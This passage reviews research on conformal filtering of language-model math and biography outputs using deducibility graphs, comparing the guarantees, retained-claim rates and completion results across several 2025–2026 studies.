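The lower bound, which is the guarantee, requires only that the passages are exchangeable. It holds however bad the graphs are, because annotators judge the remaining claims directly and bad graphs only produce more failures during calibration. The upper bound, which limits how far the filter overshoots its target, requires every graph to be an approximate deducibility graph and every unfiltered passage to contain an error.

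The therapy problem shows why a bad graph leads to overshooting. If the arrow from step 2 to step 3 is missing, a low threshold may keep steps 1 and 3 without step 2, which is incoherent, while a higher threshold keeps all three steps, which is fine. The program records the first failure, so it sets a stricter limit than it needs.

The lower half is independent of the graph only if the labels are too. Judging every possible subset of claims can take an exponential number of labels, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used "silver" labels, which take less work. An annotator decides only whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. A subset passes if it contains every ancestor of its claims and no claim that the annotator rejected. If the graph lacks the arrow from step 2 to step 3, a solution that includes step 3 but omits step 2 can pass. The guarantee then covers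 coherence as the graph defines it, which may differ from what a reader would call coherent.

### Results on mathematics and word problems

In their main experiment, Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered GPT-4's solutions to the MATH problems used by Mohri and Hashimoto. They calibrated the filter on silver labels, then had people judge the filtered solutions. The share of coherently factual solutions stayed between the theorem's lower and upper bounds, so GPT-4o's graphs were good enough for these problems. All ten of the GPT-4o graphs that the researchers checked by hand met the definition, but only four of ten graphs by Llama 3.1 70B did.

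Filtering without a graph missed its targets on this standard, although it met them when a solution only had to contain no false claims. On FELM, a collection of questions and answers with labelled claims, it fell short of every coherence target. The graph-based filter came close to its targets there, but FELM had only silver labels.

On MATH, the graph-based filter made 90% of solutions coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. Before filtering, 72% of the solutions already had no errors, which made 90% easier to reach. Deleting 64% of the solutions at random would also reach 90%, if empty answers count as successes, but would keep only 36% of the claims. Among the filtered solutions without errors, 64% still contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

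Instead of using GPT-4o's graph, a program could perhaps assume that each claim rests on the one before it. Removing one claim from such a chain also removes every claim after it. On MATH, the chain kept fewer claims than the graph at most targets. It did better on FELM, where the reasoning is probably closer to linear.

The graph-based filter's outputs were also easier to check. Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for errors in the filtered solutions. They compared cases where the two filters had left different text, but either both versions contained a false claim or neither did. GPT-4o misjudged 19% of the outputs from the graph-based filter and 37% of those from the ordinary one. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, so a missing step can evidently make correct mathematics look wrong.

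### How much text survives in later tests

In later studies, the method kept much less text. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) applied it to GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 MATH problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81% had no errors. At a 97% target, the original method kept an average of only 0.73 claims per problem. Deleting 84% of whole solutions at random would also meet that target and keep about 1.2. Few solutions contained errors, so there was little data for setting a strict threshold.

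Hittesdorf and colleagues then trained a scorer to keep as many true claims as possible after filtering. With the same target, which it narrowly missed, it kept 1.76 claims per problem, 141% more than the original method. In one solution, all 12 claims were correct, but the original method kept none of them. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which GPT-5-mini rarely used for that problem, so key steps appeared in none of the other answers. The trained scorer kept nine of the 12 claims.

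About four-fifths of the trained score for one of those steps came from its place in the solution and in the graph. A wrong argument with the same structure would have received that part of the score too, and Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that their scorer may not work on well-organized but incorrect reasoning.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, stop the reasoning early instead of pruning it afterwards. As the graph grows, a trained model estimates the risk of the claims so far, and the program adds a penalty for each claim. Generation stops when the total crosses a calibrated limit. If the penalty is large enough, the total never falls as claims are added, so continuing would not have made the text acceptable again. At a 90% target, the method kept 35% of the claims on MATH and 25% on FELM's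 questions about world knowledge. On the FELM questions, the method of Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept 17% on average and often none.

### Completing a filtered solution

A filtered solution can also be the starting point for a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the model the question and the steps left after filtering, and asked it to complete the solution. They counted the new solution as correct only if all its claims and reasoning were correct.

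| Accepted error rate of the filter | Errors in the first attempt | Errors after completing independently filtered text | Errors after completing coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 28% | 19% | 14% |

At the 5% setting, completing coherent text removed nearly two-thirds of the errors, while completing independently filtered text removed hardly any. The model got a second attempt in both cases, so that alone does not explain the difference. However, the collection has only about 50 problems, so 10% and 26% differ by around eight solutions. The advantage of completing coherent text is also smaller at the other settings.

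Wang and colleagues got a much worse result for pruning. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its GSM8K answers using either pruned graphs or their own early-stopping method. Pruning corrected 12% of the wrong answers but spoiled 70% of the right ones, while early stopping corrected 43% and spoiled 16%. Pruning also did more harm than good for two other small models and on MATH. The studies used different models and procedures, and Wang and colleagues judged answers against a reference that came from rethinking the problem, which could be wrong. Still, a model may need to be fairly capable to benefit from an incomplete solution.

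### Why biographies have no useful graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried to draw graphs for the biographies used with FActScore. The graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles. They attribute this to biographies having no inherent direction of reasoning. For example, Orrell's birth in Wales is no reason to believe that she studied in Edinburgh, and each claim makes sense without the other.

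A few claims in the Orrell biography do depend on one another, but the direction can be unclear. Claim 7, that Orrell discovered a moss on the 1903 expedition, entails claim 6, that she joined it, so in a proof the arrow would run from claim 7 to claim 6. But a reader would probably say that the discovery depends on her joining the expedition, which reverses the arrow. A model asked which claims depend on which could draw both arrows, creating a cycle.

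Missing support also does less damage in a biography than in a derivation, where the earlier steps are often the only evidence a reader has. Pipelines usually rewrite each biographical claim so that it makes sense alone, and a reader checks it against a source rather than the previous sentence. If a filter removed Orrell's birth year and kept the claim that she lived into her seventies, the reader would lose a detail but could still look up her age.

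A deducibility graph would also not capture the statistical dependence that comes from a shared subject. It is most useful for derivations and calculations, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest computer code as a natural next use. Even for derivations and calculations, GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for solutions with many claims.

### Did earlier work assume independence?

Rubin-Toles and colleagues write that Mohri and Hashimoto's approach "implicitly makes the strong assumption that subclaims are independent". This is true only in the sense that the earlier method checks each claim alone, since its guarantee does not require statistical independence.

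Mohri and Hashimoto count an answer as correct if a reference, such as Wikipedia, entails it. A reference entails a set of claims exactly when it entails each of them, so checking the claims one at a time tests their truth as well as checking them together. But this standard doesn't test whether the remaining text still supports each claim. It also assumes that a claim keeps its meaning when it stands alone. This assumption fails for a step such as "setting these two slope equations equal" once the filter has removed one of the slopes. It also failed for the merged biography of Dick Hanley, where the other claims determined which person a claim was about.

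The statistical guarantee does not require independent claims, because its proof compares whole passages. Cherian and colleagues make this especially clear by writing all the claims in a passage as one object and all their labels as another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues rely on the same property in their theorem.

Their own results confirm this. The steps of a mathematical solution depend on one another, yet the ordinary filter met its targets on MATH when the output had to contain no false claims. It missed them only when the output also had to be coherent, because it had not been calibrated for that.

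### Text that corrects itself

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, extend the method to scientific text that a system corrects as it writes. The system checks each sentence using rules for known violations of physical laws, a language model's judgement, and a comparison between text, formulas and images. If a sentence fails, the system keeps the sentences before it and writes a new continuation. It needed 2.16 attempts per problem on average.

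Mo and colleagues report that their system had an accuracy of 50.1% on PhyX, a set of physics problems with images, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4. They also report that 91.7% of its output was scientifically valid, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4. But the system ran on a different model, Doubao, and the scores reported for the baseline without the system are identical to GPT-4's, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Three partial versions of the system were also more accurate than the full one, at 51.8%, 52.4% and 53.1%.

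For the guarantee, Mo and colleagues assume that the graph is a deterministic function of the prompt and the output, built by the same rules for every example. Exchangeable passages then remain exchangeable when their graphs are included, which is enough to prove the theorem's lower bound if the labels don't depend on the graph. The labelled passages must also come from the same process of checking and rewriting, with the same settings, because a stricter check would produce different text.

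Mo and colleagues also say that their templates prevent cycles and that the graphs meet the definition of an approximate deducibility graph "by construction". Fixed rules can guarantee that a graph has no cycles, but not that it meets the definition, since a rule can miss the same dependency every time. Elsewhere they allow for missed dependencies, stating that if the templates capture a share 1 − ε of the true dependencies, the rate of valid outputs is at least (1 − α)(1 − ε), or 81% when α and ε are both 0.1. But missing a tenth of the dependencies can affect more than a tenth of the passages. If every passage has ten dependencies and the templates miss one in each, every passage could be missing a necessary step.

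The paper also proves that everything before the first rejected sentence is valid, but the proof assumes that any sentence that passes the checks is correct. In Mo and colleagues' own figures, the error rate is 2% for the claims with the highest deducibility scores. If errors at that rate were independent, 18% of passages with ten such claims would contain at least one error.
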